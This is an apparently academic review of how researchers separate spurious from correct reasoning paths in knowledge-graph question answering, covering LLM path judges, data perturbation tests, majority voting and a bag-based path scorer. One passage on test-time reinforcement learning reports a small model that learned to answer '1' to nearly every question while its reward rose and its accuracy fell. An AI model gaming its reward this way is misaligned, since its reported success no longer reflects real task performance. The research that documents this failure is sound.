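Nieuw-Weerdinge's direct link to the Netherlands is also a shortcut, since it skips the administrative region mentioned in the question. Cattaneo and colleagues still accept it as sound. Unlike the inference that a saint's grandchildren are saints, this shortcut rests on a general rule. A village is in the same country as the municipality it belongs to, so the two paths must agree.

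*HiddenPathQA* (2026), a set of 1,055 multiple-choice questions about paths in Wikidata, excludes such cases. A program discards any question whose reference path has a one-hop equivalent, meaning a single relation that joins the same two ends and has the same meaning. The requirement that the meaning match separates Nieuw-Weerdinge's shortcut from Gregory's. Discarding these questions makes the test cleaner, but someone who builds traces for an existing dataset has to deal with the questions already in it.

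### Would the path fail in a changed graph?

Pasupat and Liang noticed that a spurious program eventually gives a wrong answer when the data change. If the athlete had run a slower relay in China, the program that looks for the longest time would return China, while the right answer would still be Thailand. Similarly, in the Crichton example, the query without a date limit returns too many books on a more complete graph, because it includes *The Lost World*, which he published in 1995.

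This suggests a definition that doesn't depend on anyone's sense of what a path means. Here z(G) is the set of entities that path z reaches in graph G, and q(G) is the set of right answers to the question in that graph. A path is sound if z(G′) = q(G′) for every changed graph G′, and spurious if this fails for at least one. The hard part is deciding which changes to allow.

The test is too strict if it allows every change. Suppose we edit the graph so that the municipality of Emmen is in Germany, but leave the direct link from Nieuw-Weerdinge to the Netherlands. The two paths now disagree, so the test rejects a sound shortcut only because the edit put a village in a different country from its own municipality. The athlete's table has the same problem. A program can implement "last" as the lowest row or as the latest year, and both work while the rows are in date order, but the lowest-row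 version fails if we shuffle them.

Deleting facts can also make a correct path look wrong. Without the triple for Costa's place of death, the correct path returns nothing. Pasupat and Liang guard against this by ensuring their altered tables still contain every entity and relation the candidate programs use.

If we allow only changes found in real data, the test becomes too lenient. Suppose we try Costa's citizenship path on four other people and check whether it gives the country where each of them died. If nine in ten people die in their country of citizenship, the path passes all four trials about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). A path that picked one of 200 countries at random would pass all four about once in 1.6 billion attempts. The changes that expose correlated relations are the unusual ones, such as a politician who died in exile.

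The test also doesn't distinguish incomplete paths from spurious ones, since both fail once the data change enough. It also requires q(G′), the right answer on the altered graph. Pasupat and Liang paid crowd workers to answer their questions again on the altered tables. That works for a table of five rows, but a person can't look up an answer in an altered copy of Freebase.

A workable version of the test therefore allows only edits that produce a graph that could be true. The edits must respect rules such as the one about villages and municipalities, and they must not delete the facts that the question needs. Under these restrictions, Nieuw-Weerdinge's shortcut passes, but Gregory's fails because an edited graph could include a grandchild who was never canonized. The test makes the judgement more precise, but someone still has to decide which regularities are rules and which are only tendencies.

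### How often the shortest path is the wrong one

In GTSQA, the overlap between shortest paths and reference traces falls with every added hop. The table gives Cattaneo and colleagues' averages per test question.

| Hops | Reference triples that lie on shortest paths | Triples in the reference | Shortest-path triples that belong to the reference | Triples on shortest paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
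| 1 | 100% | 2.37 | 91.0% | 2.67 |
| 2 | 89.8% | 3.08 | 52.7% | 19.6 |
| 3 | 54.7% | 3.6 | 29.6% | 46.3 |
| 4 | 27.5% | 4 | 13.3% | 100.4 |

Shortcuts explain why reference triples go missing. If no shortcut exists, the reference path is one of the shortest paths, and the search collects all of it. All the four-hop test questions are single chains, so each one without a shortcut contributes 100% to the average in the second column. That average is 27.5%, so at least 72% of these questions have a shortcut. The exact figure is uncertain because there are only 50 four-hop questions, but the trend from one hop to four is steep.

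The surplus triples come mainly from parallel paths, which are different routes of the same minimal length. Cattaneo and colleagues found that the number of parallel paths grows exponentially with the distance between the question's entity and the answer. At most one of these paths is the reference path, and none of them is if there is a shortcut.

The 13.3% figure makes the four-hop evidence look better than it is because it averages each question's own percentage, so a question with only a few shortest-path triples counts as much as one with hundreds. On average, a question has roughly 100 triples on its shortest paths, and these include about 1.1 of its four reference triples. Across all these questions, then, only about 1% of the shortest-path triples are reference triples.

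These numbers measure disagreement with a reference, and some of the disagreement is harmless. A valid alternative like Nieuw-Weerdinge's direct link counts against the shortest paths, and so does a triple that expresses the same fact through an inverse relation. To test whether shortest paths still contain enough information, Cattaneo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini all the triples on them and asked it to answer the test questions. They had kept only questions that this model answers correctly from the reference triples, so any failure had to come from the change in evidence.

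Accuracy fell sharply as the number of hops grew. Across question types, it also closely tracked how many of the reference triples the shortest paths contained. The evidence always included the correct answer, because every shortest path ends there. If the shortest paths had contained valid substitutes for most of the missing triples, the model should have done much better on the long questions.

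The experiment doesn't show whether the model failed because it lacked the right triples or had too many wrong ones, since both problems get worse with each hop. Another result from Cattaneo and colleagues suggests that missing triples matter more. They tested SubgraphRAG, which scores all the triples near a question's entities and passes the best 200 to the model. Only 1.3% of the triples it retrieved belonged to the reference trace, but it found 79% of the reference triples, and GPT-5-mini answered 78% of the questions correctly from this evidence. Luo and colleagues' system retrieved less clutter, with 24% of its triples belonging to the reference trace, but it found only 55% of the reference triples and led to correct answers on 67% of the questions. GPT-5-mini handles long, cluttered evidence better than smaller models do, so clutter probably explains some of GPT-4o-mini's failures too.

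## Asking a language model whether a path matches the question

A graph search doesn't show which of its candidate paths match the question, and with tens of thousands of training questions, researchers usually leave that judgement to a language model. Yan and colleagues' search-and-verify procedure uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and inexpensive Google model from 2025. Gemini checks whether each candidate path corresponds logically to the intent of the question. The program keeps the accepted paths as ground truth, and their triples later serve as the checklist for the path reward.

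Yan and colleagues labelled four datasets this way: WebQSP, CWQ, GrailQA and QALD-10, a smaller set of expert-written questions about Wikidata. A fifth dataset in their experiments, 2WikiMultihopQA, comes with the triples behind each answer.

They describe the judging step in only a few sentences. Their appendix includes the prompts for four other tasks, such as writing demonstrations and scoring finished reasoning, but not the one for judging paths. They don't report what share of paths the model accepted or how often its judgements were right, although they could have compared its choices with the annotated queries in WebQSP, CWQ and GrailQA. They also don't say what they did when the model accepted several paths for one question, or none.

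Yan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer the test questions using their graphs, which gives indirect evidence of its reliability as a verifier. It found at least one correct answer for 91.8% of WebQSP's questions but only 65.5% of CWQ's. Judging a path should be easier than finding one, because the answer is already known, and some of the failures may come from facts missing from the graph. Still, a model that fails on about a third of CWQ's questions will probably also misread some of them when it judges their paths.

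Gemini also wrote the reasoning that Yan and colleagues' model first learned to imitate, so if Gemini consistently misinterprets a certain relation, the mistake can enter both the demonstrations and the reward.

### One question and five paths

Gao and colleagues give a question from CWQ's training set that is good for testing a prompt: "What language would be spoken in the region where the Khorshid newspaper is circulated?" Five paths lead from Khorshid to the recorded answer.

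| Path from Khorshid | Question that the path answers |
|---|---|
| language | What language is the newspaper in? |
| language → countries where people speak it → official language | What are the official languages of the countries that use the newspaper's language? |
| circulation area → films about the area → language of the film | What languages are films about the region in? |
| circulation area → languages spoken | What languages do people speak where the newspaper circulates? |
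| language → language family → languages | Which languages belong to the same family as the newspaper's? |

A developer might give a model the question and one of these paths, then ask, "Does this path match the intent of the question? Answer yes or no." The paths through films and language families are easy to reject. The one-step path to the newspaper's own language is harder to reject because it starts from the right newspaper and ends at a language, and "intent" is vague enough that the model could accept it.

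A stricter instruction would be "Match each condition in the question to a step in the path, and answer yes only if every condition has one." Under this instruction, the one-step path fails because it has no step for the region. The path through the circulation area to the languages spoken there passes, and it is also the path in the annotated query.

Gao and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to label this question by the method of Yao and colleagues. They report that it put the one-step path first, a mistake that the loose wording makes more likely. The choice has some basis, since publishers mostly use a language that local readers understand, but there are exceptions. For a Persian newspaper that circulated in Los Angeles, the one-step path would lead only to Persian, while the annotated path would also lead to English.

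The strict instruction has a cost, though. Neither of the two paths for the Colorado River question covers both the river and the time zone, so a model that followed the instruction would reject both and leave the question without a trace. A looser prompt would accept both, but it might also accept a third path, which appears in Yan and colleagues' transcript of a rival system:

Colorado River → *basin countries* → United States → *administrative divisions* → Arizona

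This path starts at the river and ends at a state, but the same relations also lead to Florida and Maine.

### Verdicts, selections and rankings

A developer can avoid part of this problem by changing what the model returns. Yan and colleagues ask the model for a verdict on each path. If every path has its own prompt, the other candidates can't influence the verdict, and the model can reject every path. But the model also can't compare paths, and Khorshid's one-step path looks more reasonable alone than beside a path that includes the circulation area.

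Yao and colleagues instead show GPT-4o the question with the whole list of candidate paths and keep the ones it selects. When it selects several, they draw one at random at each training step and treat it as the correct path. For a two-part question, the retriever therefore learns from one half of the evidence at a time.

Zou and colleagues also have a model select from a list, but they ask for a set of paths that together give sufficient and coherent evidence for the answer. Asking for a set suits the Colorado River question better, because the model can select the river path and the time-zone path together even though neither is enough alone. The prompt includes worked examples with explanations.

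When a model selects paths from a list, their order matters. Zou and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models reason worse when facts come in an unhelpful order and often miss information in the middle of a long input. When Yao and colleagues broke retrieved paths into triples and shuffled them, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini answered CWQ's questions noticeably less well, although the facts were the same. That experiment tested answering, not labelling, so it doesn't show how often order changes a label.

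Breadth-first search finds short paths before long ones, so if the program passes the list on in that order, a model that favours early items will also favour shortcuts. Khorshid's one-step path is the first of the five in Gao and colleagues' listing, so its position may have helped it. A developer could test for this by shuffling the list, asking again and checking whether the selection changes, though this doubles the number of calls.

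A different weakness of ranking is that some path always comes first, even when all of them are wrong. The question about Charlton Heston's birthplace has no correct path to its recorded answer, Los Angeles, but a ranking would still put some path first. Selection can go wrong in the same way if the model looks for the best path available. Yao and colleagues defend the path through a place where Heston lived, partly because the graph gave no explicit birth data. It would have been better to label that question as having no correct path.

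Another design checks each step separately. Gao and colleagues describe FiDeLiS, an answering system that verifies each step against the graph before taking the next one. This check can catch false steps when a model writes its own, but it adds little when the candidates come from a graph search, because their facts are already in the graph.

A step check could also ask at each hop whether the relation helps to answer the question. This would stop the Khorshid path that turns from the circulation area to films. It would be less likely to stop the one-step path, whose only relation is about language, because that path's fault is an omission that can be seen only by comparing the complete path with the complete question.

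### Relation names and unnamed nodes

A verifier usually sees the names of entities and relations, and these can be misleading or incomplete. The easy cases are the ones where the names belong to another subject. For the question about a country that imports from Japan, the transcript of the rival system includes this path:

Japan → *languages spoken* → English → *countries spoken in* → Sudan

The path reaches the right answer, but it is clear from its relation names that it isn't about trade. Spurious paths are harder to spot when their relations share a topic with the question, as "places lived" does with a question about birthplaces.

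Freebase's unnamed nodes cause subtler problems. The correct trade path from Japan to Sudan runs through the node "m.048prwp". The relation names around such nodes suggest that each is a record of trade between two places. But Yan and colleagues' trained model first described this one as a place that imports from Sudan, then as a place that imports from Japan and exports to Sudan. Yan and colleagues adopt the second reading and present it as a new reasoning pattern their model discovered. A verifier that made the same mistake could reject the correct path, because buying from one of Japan's customers is different from buying from Japan.

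An example from Yao and colleagues shows what else these nodes can hide. The question is "What are the official bird and flower of the state whose capital is Lansing?" These are two of the candidate paths to the American robin:

Lansing → *state* → Michigan → *official symbols* → m.04st85s → *symbol* → American robin

State bird → *symbols of this kind* → m.04st83j → *symbol* → American robin

Yao and colleagues accept the Lansing path and reject the other because it has no connection to Michigan. But the Lansing path is incomplete, since its relations would also lead to any other symbol recorded for Michigan. The rejected path does specify the kind of symbol, but the identifiers differ, so the two paths go through different records and can't be combined. The robin is also the state bird of Connecticut and Wisconsin, and the rejected path probably goes through the record for one of them.

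A model could detect the mismatch only by comparing two meaningless identifiers, and even those may be lost if a program first merges paths that have the same relations. A simple fix is to replace each identifier with the contents of its record, such as "state: Michigan; kind: state bird; symbol: American robin". The model would then have the facts it needs to tell the records apart.

### How often GPT-4o picked the reference path

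Gao and colleagues tested a language model's judgement on 200 questions from WebQSP and 200 from CWQ. They also used these questions to test how well the final answer identifies the path from the annotated query. They ranked each question's paths in six ways, compared the rankings with the annotated path, and averaged the results over five runs.

Two of the methods need no training. One measures the similarity between numerical representations of the question and the path, and the other measures overlap with the answer set. Gao and colleagues also trained two small models with conventional objectives. A classifier learned to predict whether a path reaches an answer, and a ranking model learned to score paths that reach an answer above paths that don't. Neither objective distinguishes between paths that reach an answer. The remaining methods are GPT-4o and Gao and colleagues' own path scorer,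 a small model that also learns from answers but doesn't treat every path that reaches one as correct.

The table gives the share of questions for which each method ranked the reference path first. It also gives the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is the average over questions of a score that is 1 if the reference path ranks first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Both are percentages.

| Method | WebQSP: first | WebQSP: MRR | CWQ: first | CWQ: MRR |
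|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of question and path | 56.9 | 70.2 | 29.3 | 44.3 |
| Overlap with the answer set | 71.3 | 81.6 | 22.2 | 38.9 |
| Trained classifier | 55.7 | 70.4 | 25.7 | 37.2 |
| Trained ranking model | 72.8 | 81.4 | 30.0 | 41.5 |
| GPT-4o | 88.6 | 92.3 | 56.5 | 68.1 |
| Gao and colleagues' path scorer | 90.2 | 93.1 | 71.8 | 78.7 |

GPT-4o did far better than the simple methods, so reading the question helps a lot. On CWQ, it ranked the reference path first almost twice as often as the similarity measure, but it ranked another path first for 43.5% of the questions.

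The MRR gives an idea of how far off these rankings were. On CWQ, GPT-4o ranked the reference path first for 56.5% of the questions and had an MRR of 68.1, so the 43.5% it missed contribute the other 11.6 points. Their average reciprocal rank is therefore 0.27, about what it would be if the reference path always came third or fourth. Since a second-place ranking counts as 0.5, the reference path was among GPT-4o's top two for at most about 80% of the CWQ questions. Keeping two paths instead of one would recover some of the missing traces, but every question would then have at least one path other than the reference.

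With 200 questions, sampling error is about seven percentage points either way for the CWQ figure and about four for WebQSP. GPT-4o scored 1.6 points lower than the path scorer on WebQSP, which could easily be chance, but the 15.3-point difference on CWQ probably isn't. Results were similar on development questions, which the path scorer had not trained on. On these, GPT-4o put the reference path first for 83.3% of WebQSP questions and 59.7% of CWQ questions, compared with 88.3% and 70.3% for the path scorer.

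GPT-4o also fell further behind the path scorer as the number of candidate paths grew. Some decline in accuracy is unavoidable for any method, because each extra path is another chance to make a mistake. Even if a model ranks the reference path above any single rival 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it would rank that path first only 63% of the time with nine rivals and 23% with 29.

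Some of GPT-4o's misses on CWQ may not be mistakes. Ranking a valid alternative above the reference path counts as a miss. The three-hop limit may also have excluded some reference paths from the candidates, and Gao and colleagues don't mention removing those questions. The path scorer ranked the same candidates and put the reference path first for 71.8% of the questions, so the limit can account for at most 28.2 of the 43.5 percentage points that GPT-4o missed.

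These percentages also don't measure the accuracy of Yan and colleagues' labels. They used a different model and asked it to accept or reject each path, so it could accept the reference path along with three spurious ones. Their labels also cover questions with only one candidate path, where there is nothing to rank. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o and would probably do better on both tasks, but even a stronger model can't recover information that the prompt leaves out, such as the contents of an unnamed record.

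### Stronger and weaker judges

Yao et al. and Zou et al. each tested their verifiers indirectly, by training retrievers on labels from different sources and measuring how well GPT-4o-mini answered questions from what each retriever found. The table gives average F1 scores, which are comparable only within one group's experiment because the two groups used different retrievers.

| Experiment | Source of the labels | WebQSP | CWQ |
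|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Shortest paths, no verifier | 78.6 | 54.7 |
| Yao and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 78.6 | 54.6 |
| Yao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 79.8 | 56.8 |
| Zou and colleagues | Shortest paths, no verifier | 76.6 | 57.6 |
| Zou and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 77.0 | 60.6 |
| Zou and colleagues | Small Llama model | 78.0 | 60.1 |
| Zou and colleagues | Only triples chosen by both models | 77.5 | 59.4 |
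| Zou and colleagues | Triples chosen by either model | 77.0 | 60.2 |

The two experiments gave different results for GPT-4o-mini. Yao and colleagues found that its labels were no better than shortest paths, and they conclude that a weaker model may be unable to pick out the right paths. In Zou and colleagues' experiment, the same model raised F1 on CWQ by three points, and a Llama model with only eight billion parameters did about as well.

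The difference may come from how hard each task was. Zou and colleagues merge similar paths before the model sees them and show it worked examples. Yao and colleagues' candidates include paths up to two hops longer than the shortest, which gives the model more chances to choose wrongly. Neither group tested these choices in isolation, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, a developer with a cheap model could gain more by shortening the candidate list than by switching to a stronger model.

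Zou and colleagues' results also count against a common remedy for unreliable judges, keeping only what two of them agree on. On CWQ, using only the triples that both models chose gave slightly worse answers than using either model's full selection. Requiring agreement removes some wrong triples, but it also removes every correct triple that only one model chose. It brought no clear benefit here, though differences of about a point don't show that it is harmful.

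### What the labels cost

Gao and colleagues measured the cost of Yao and colleagues' method, which makes one GPT-4o call per training question. Each call used about 2,100 tokens for WebQSP and 3,400 for CWQ. They calculated the dollar cost from GPT-4o's September 2026 rates.

| Dataset | Training questions | Total tokens | Total price | Price per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 2,826 | 6 million | $22 | 0.8 cents |
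| CWQ | 27,639 | 93 million | $318 | 1.2 cents |

This cost is small beside the other costs of such a project, although Gao and colleagues describe it as substantial. Yan and colleagues' reinforcement learning on CWQ took 509.6 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, which would cost about $1,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, or three times the price of the labels. Human annotation would also cost more than the labels, because annotating WebQSP's training questions would take more than 16 hours at 21 seconds per question, the speed of the expert Yih and colleagues timed.

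The number of input tokens depends on the design. The next table assumes 200 tokens for the question and instructions and 40 for each path, and ignores the model's replies. The two numbers of candidates are roughly Zou and colleagues' averages for GrailQA, the first after merging and the second before. The last column is for a ranking built by comparing every pair of paths.

| Candidates | A separate verdict on each path | One selection from the list | A comparison of every pair |
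|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 calls, 3,360 tokens | 1 call, 760 tokens | 91 calls, 25,480 tokens |
| 275 | 275 calls, 66,000 tokens | 1 call, 11,200 tokens | 37,675 calls, 10.5 million tokens |

When candidates are merged, even separate verdicts use a manageable number of tokens. Without merging, comparing every pair for a single question would use more tokens than Yao and colleagues' method used for all of WebQSP.

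Labeling fewer questions also saves money. Zou and colleagues found that their system, trained on 5% of the data, gave better answers on CWQ than an earlier system, SubgraphRAG, trained on 80%. At the prices above, GPT-4o labels for 5% of CWQ would cost about $16. But their system also arranges the retrieved triples into connected chains before the model answers, so the labels account for only part of the improvement. With the full training set, the rearrangement alone raised F1 from 61.8 to 66.0, and adding the model-selected labels raised it to 68.0.

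Using a language model to judge paths costs much more if it is done during reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues describe KG-Hopper, which rewards paths this way. In their own reinforcement learning on CWQ, they used the small path scorer instead, sampling 128 paths per update for 7,893 updates. A language model would have had to judge about a million paths, compared with 27,639 calls to label the training questions once in advance.

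## Separating correct from spurious paths without a language-model judge

A small path scorer takes little enough compute to run a million times during training, but it has to learn which paths are right from something other than a language model's judgments. Researchers have looked for evidence in how a candidate path behaves when the data change, how far candidates agree, whether a program can recover the question from the candidate, and patterns across thousands of questions. Most of these ideas date from 2016 to 2023, when semantic parsers were small networks trained from scratch on tables and toy pictures. Language models have since replaced those parsers, but new methods keep reusing the ideas and have the same weaknesses.

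### Changing the data

One test is to try each candidate in several situations where the right answer is known. If a wrong candidate has probability p of giving the right answer in one situation, it has probability p^k of doing so in all k independent situations. Out of N wrong candidates, N·p^k pass on average. The table uses N = 1,000.

| p | 1 situation | 4 situations | 10 situations | 50 situations |
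|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/200 (one country picked at random) | 5 | fewer than 0.001 | fewer than 0.001 | fewer than 0.001 |
| 1/2 (true or false) | 500 | 62.5 | 1 | fewer than 0.001 |
| 0.9 (a correlated relation) | 900 | 656 | 349 | 5 |
| 1 (always the same answer) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If each of N spurious paths has probability p of surviving a test in a new situation, it takes about log N / log(1/p) situations to bring the expected number of survivors below one. For N = 1,000, that is 10 situations when p = 1/2 but 66 when p = 0.9. The formula assumes the situations are independent, so extra ones help less when they resemble one another.

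Pasupat and Liang had only one table per question, so they had to generate the other situations. They rebuilt each table column by column, filling each column with cells drawn from the original one and keeping sorted columns sorted. In one altered version of the athlete's table, the athlete finishes first in Germany in 2003 and in China in 2005, and the longest time belongs to a seventh-place finish in Hungary. A correct program returns China. A program that looks for the longest time returns Hungary, and one that looks for the longest time among first-place finishes returns Germany.

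People had to answer each question again on the altered tables, so Pasupat and Liang selected five tables per question from 30 they had generated. They ran every candidate on all 30, about 25,000 candidates for an average question, and grouped the candidates that gave identical answers on every table. They then picked the five tables whose answers would split the groups most finely. With eight equally likely groups, tables that split them four and four leave 2 bits of uncertainty about which group is correct, while a split of seven and one leaves about 2.5 bits.

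When Pasupat and Liang generated the answers for the five tables with a program they had written by hand, the test removed 98.3% of the spurious programs. If the tables were independent, the 1.7% survival rate would mean that a spurious program matched the right answer on each table about 44% of the time (0.44⁵ ≈ 0.017). That is far more often than chance would produce, probably because many spurious programs share most of their parts with a correct one.

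Answers from crowd workers were less reliable. They eliminated every candidate for 11.3% of the questions and the correct group for another 9%, because some workers made mistakes, some altered tables made no sense (a person could die before being born), and some questions changed meaning on the new data. For the remaining questions, the test removed 92.1% of the spurious programs. When Pasupat and Liang allowed one disagreement out of five, the share of questions left with no candidate fell to 3%, but the share of spurious programs removed also fell, to 78%.

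A language model can now answer the altered questions instead, as Hegde (2026) shows with school mathematics problems in *Detection Is Not Enough*. A program turns the equations in a model's written solution into a formula, changes one number in the question, and calculates the formula's new answer. It then asks the same model the changed question and compares the model's answer with the formula's.

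In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The model wrongly multiplied 16 by 3 and arrived at $82, although its arithmetic was correct. With the price changed to $5, the formula from that solution gives $205, but the model answered $450, so the test rejected the solution.

Hegde used LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old and weak model. Among the 847 solutions the program could test, 31.6% had the right answer, compared with 60.6% of those that passed. But the test also rejected 45.5% of the solutions with right answers, largely because the model could answer only 28.6% of the changed questions correctly. A stronger model should cause fewer false rejections, but it may not stop wrong solutions from passing when the model makes the same mistake on both versions of the question.

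A separate check used the true answers to the changed questions, which makes it more relevant to building traces. Of the solutions that had reached the right answer, 77.9% also gave the right answer to the changed question. The other 22.1% include both spurious reasoning and sound solutions that the program failed to convert into a formula.

### Pooling evidence from similar sentences

The picture dataset that Goldman and colleagues used supplies four situations for each sentence, so they did not need to create more. When they rewarded programs for being right on one picture at a time instead of on all four, learning failed. The parser judged 58.2% of the development examples correctly, barely more than the 55.3% it would have scored by always answering "true".

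A parser trained from scratch with all four answers required to be right still reached only 53.2%, because it seldom found a correct program to learn from. Goldman and colleagues solved this by pooling sentences with the same structure. "There are exactly 3 yellow squares touching the wall" and "There are at least 2 blue circles touching the wall" both become the same pattern, with slots for the quantity, colour and shape. A cache records how often each program pattern has been right for each sentence pattern, and the parser tries the most successful ones first on similar sentences.

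Pooling increases k. If ten sentences share a pattern, a wrong program pattern has to give the correct answer on 40 pictures instead of four. Goldman and colleagues also wrote programs by hand for 106 sentence patterns and used them to generate 6,158 training examples. With the cache, these examples and a second model to rank the results, accuracy reached 85.7%. Without the cache it was 77.2%, and without the generated examples it was 71.4%, so the improvement depended on human annotation as well as on consistency.

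Gupta and colleagues used phrases shared between sentences as evidence for which programs are correct. If two sentences both contain "yellow object above a black object", the parts of their programs that represent this phrase should be the same. During training, they add a reward equal to the overlap (F1) between those parts. If one program uses the functions *yellow*, *above* and *black* for the phrase and the other uses only *yellow* and *black*, precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and the added reward is 0.8. Since the correct program for the second sentence is also unknown, they average the reward over several candidate programs, weighted by their probability.

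This works only if the programming language expresses a phrase in the same way everywhere, and the existing language did not. It had one function for counting colours in a whole picture and another for counting them inside a box. Gupta and colleagues redesigned it, which produced most of the gain. The new language raised the share of public test sentences that the parser labelled correctly for all four pictures from 61.3% to 69.6%, and the extra reward raised it to 71.0%. When Lee and colleagues later improved the search for candidate programs, the reward no longer helped.

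The same idea applies to knowledge graphs, where "die in" should usually correspond to the place-of-death relation. But consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, because a parser that used the citizenship relation for every question about where someone died would also be consistent.

### Voting among the candidates

Lee and colleagues needed neither new answers nor hand-written patterns. They assumed that correct programs behave alike and spurious ones differ in many ways, so the odd ones out are probably wrong. Their method has four steps:

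1. Collect the programs that give the right answer for a sentence on all four of its pictures.
2. Run them on about 80 other pictures, taken from training examples with similar sentences.
3. For each picture, find the most common result.
4. Score each program by how often it gives that result, and discard those below a threshold of 0.8.

Correct programs don't have to be a majority for this to work. Suppose they make up a share c of the pool, and a share g of the wrong programs give the right result on some picture. The right result wins if

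c + (1 − c)·g > 1/2

With c = 0.2 and g = 0.5, the right result gets 60% of the votes. If the wrong programs share a flaw and g falls to 0.3, the right result gets only 44% and loses the vote.

Costa's graph shows how easily that could happen. Suppose we apply its four relation paths to another Portuguese foreign minister, a citizen of Portugal who died in exile in Brazil. Only the correct path returns Brazil. The citizenship path and the two paths through the ministerial post return Portugal, so the correct path loses the vote three to one. All four paths agree for ministers who died in Portugal, which means the vote penalizes the correct path only in the cases that could show the other paths are wrong.

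Lee and colleagues report a case with the sentence "There are 2 black blocks". The program for "at least two black blocks" scored 1.0. The program for "exactly two", which they consider correct, scored 0.62, so the vote discarded it. A program that checks only whether any box contains an object also scored 1.0. Every picture in this dataset contains objects, so that program always returns "true", and its perfect score means that "true" won the vote on every picture. The pictures came from similar sentences, and apparently none had fewer than two black blocks.

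Goldman and colleagues take the opposite view of this wording and list "exactly 2" as a misreading of "there are 2". Voting cannot settle a disagreement about what the sentence means.

Such failures seem to have been uncommon. Lee and colleagues labelled the candidate programs for 30 training sentences by hand and found that 99.5% of the programs the vote discarded were spurious. However, the vote discarded only 40% of the spurious programs. Raising the threshold to 1.0 increased this to 82% with almost the same precision, but produced a worse parser, perhaps because it removed too many candidates early in training.

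They also tried giving some programs more votes than others. Weighting programs by how many of the sentence's words they covered helped slightly, but weighting them by the probability the parser assigned them made the resulting parser worse than one trained without any filter. The method also has little effect when the pool is small.

Researchers now more often apply voting to language models' answers. When a question has no recorded answer, they sample many answers and treat the most common one as correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if a question has two possible answers and each sample is right less than half the time, the majority becomes more likely to be wrong as samples are added. At 40% accuracy, a single sample is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of five 68%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. *Tool Verification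 for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder.

Training on these votes can make the error worse. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a small model trained on its own majority answers ended up answering "1" to nearly every question. Its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while its reward rose. As a precaution, *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding the leading answer only when it is far ahead of the others. Someone choosing between paths could likewise leave a question without a trace when the vote is close.

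### Recovering the question from the query

The known answer doesn't supply p(z | q), the probability of a trace given the question. Bayes' rule offers a way to estimate it from the other direction:

p(z | q) ∝ p(q | z) · p(z)

If all traces are equally likely beforehand, the best trace is the one from which a model could most easily reconstruct the question. Cheng and Lapata (2018) built a parser on this principle in *Weakly-supervised Neural Semantic Parsing with a Generative Ranker*. They trained one network to turn questions into queries and an inverse parser to predict the question word by word from a query.

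One of Cheng and Lapata's questions is "which baseball teams were coached by dave eiland". A spurious query looks up the teams in his batting statistics, and the correct one looks up his coaching jobs. Both can return the right team if a coach once played for it. Suppose the inverse parser gives the word "coached" a probability of 0.2 given the coaching query and 0.002 given the batting query, and predicts the other words equally well from both. The coaching query then becomes 100 times as likely as the batting query. Before they added the inverse parser, their system ranked the batting query higher.

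The inverse parser had no correct pairs of queries and questions to learn from, so it learned from the queries that the main parser proposed, including spurious ones. If the main parser often proposes batting statistics for questions about coaches, the inverse parser learns to predict "coached" from batting statistics, and its score then favors the wrong queries. To limit this, Cheng and Lapata first trained the main parser on its own, then trained the inverse parser without letting it influence the main one, and connected the two only in the last phase.

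F1 rose only slightly, from 17.30 to 17.33 on GraphQuestions and from 32.4 to 33.1 on Spades, two datasets based on Freebase. First teaching the inverse parser a lexicon that links phrases to relations and entities raised F1 further, to 17.67 and 35.5. The method therefore needed some outside knowledge of which words go with which relations. A modern language model already has much of that knowledge, and the verifiers in Yao et al. and Yan et al. compare the question with the path directly.

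### Scoring all the paths to an answer together

Gao and colleagues train a path scorer without a second set of answers or verdicts from a language model. A fixed text encoder turns the question and the relation names into vectors, and a small network with about half a million parameters combines them into a score s for each path. The function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts this score into a number between 0 and 1. The training set for each question contains every path that reaches an answer and a random sample of paths that don't.

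An ordinary classifier would label every path that reaches an answer as correct. Gao and colleagues instead put all the paths that reach the same answer a into a bag, and require only that the bag as a whole score well. The bag's prediction is a weighted average in which high-scoring paths count most:

ω_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

ŷ_a = Σ_i ω_i · σ(s_i)

One good path is enough to satisfy this requirement, so the others can have low scores. A separate penalty applies to each path according to its impurity, the fraction of the entities it retrieves that are not recorded answers. If E_i is the set of entities that path i retrieves and A is the set of recorded answers, then

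ξ_i = 1 − |E_i ∩ A| / |E_i|

The full loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

L = −(1/|A⁺|) · Σ_a log ŷ_a − (1/|Z|) · Σ_i ξ_i · log(1 − σ(s_i))

Here A⁺ is the set of answers that at least one path reaches, and Z is the set of all candidate paths, including those that reach no answer.

In this example, a question has one answer and two paths. The pure path retrieves only the answer, so its impurity is 0. The impure path retrieves the answer and three wrong entities, so its impurity is 3/4. The table gives the loss for four combinations of σ(s), using natural logarithms.

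| Pure path | Impure path | Bag prediction | Loss from the bag | Penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The last three rows satisfy the bag almost equally well, so only the penalty distinguishes them. It is much lower when the pure path has a high score and the other path has a low one.

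If both paths are pure, the penalty disappears and the loss is the same whichever path has the high score. This happens in Costa's graph if each of the four paths retrieves only Portugal, and it happens with the question about Elon Musk's sibling. For such questions, the scorer has to rely on what it has learned from other questions.

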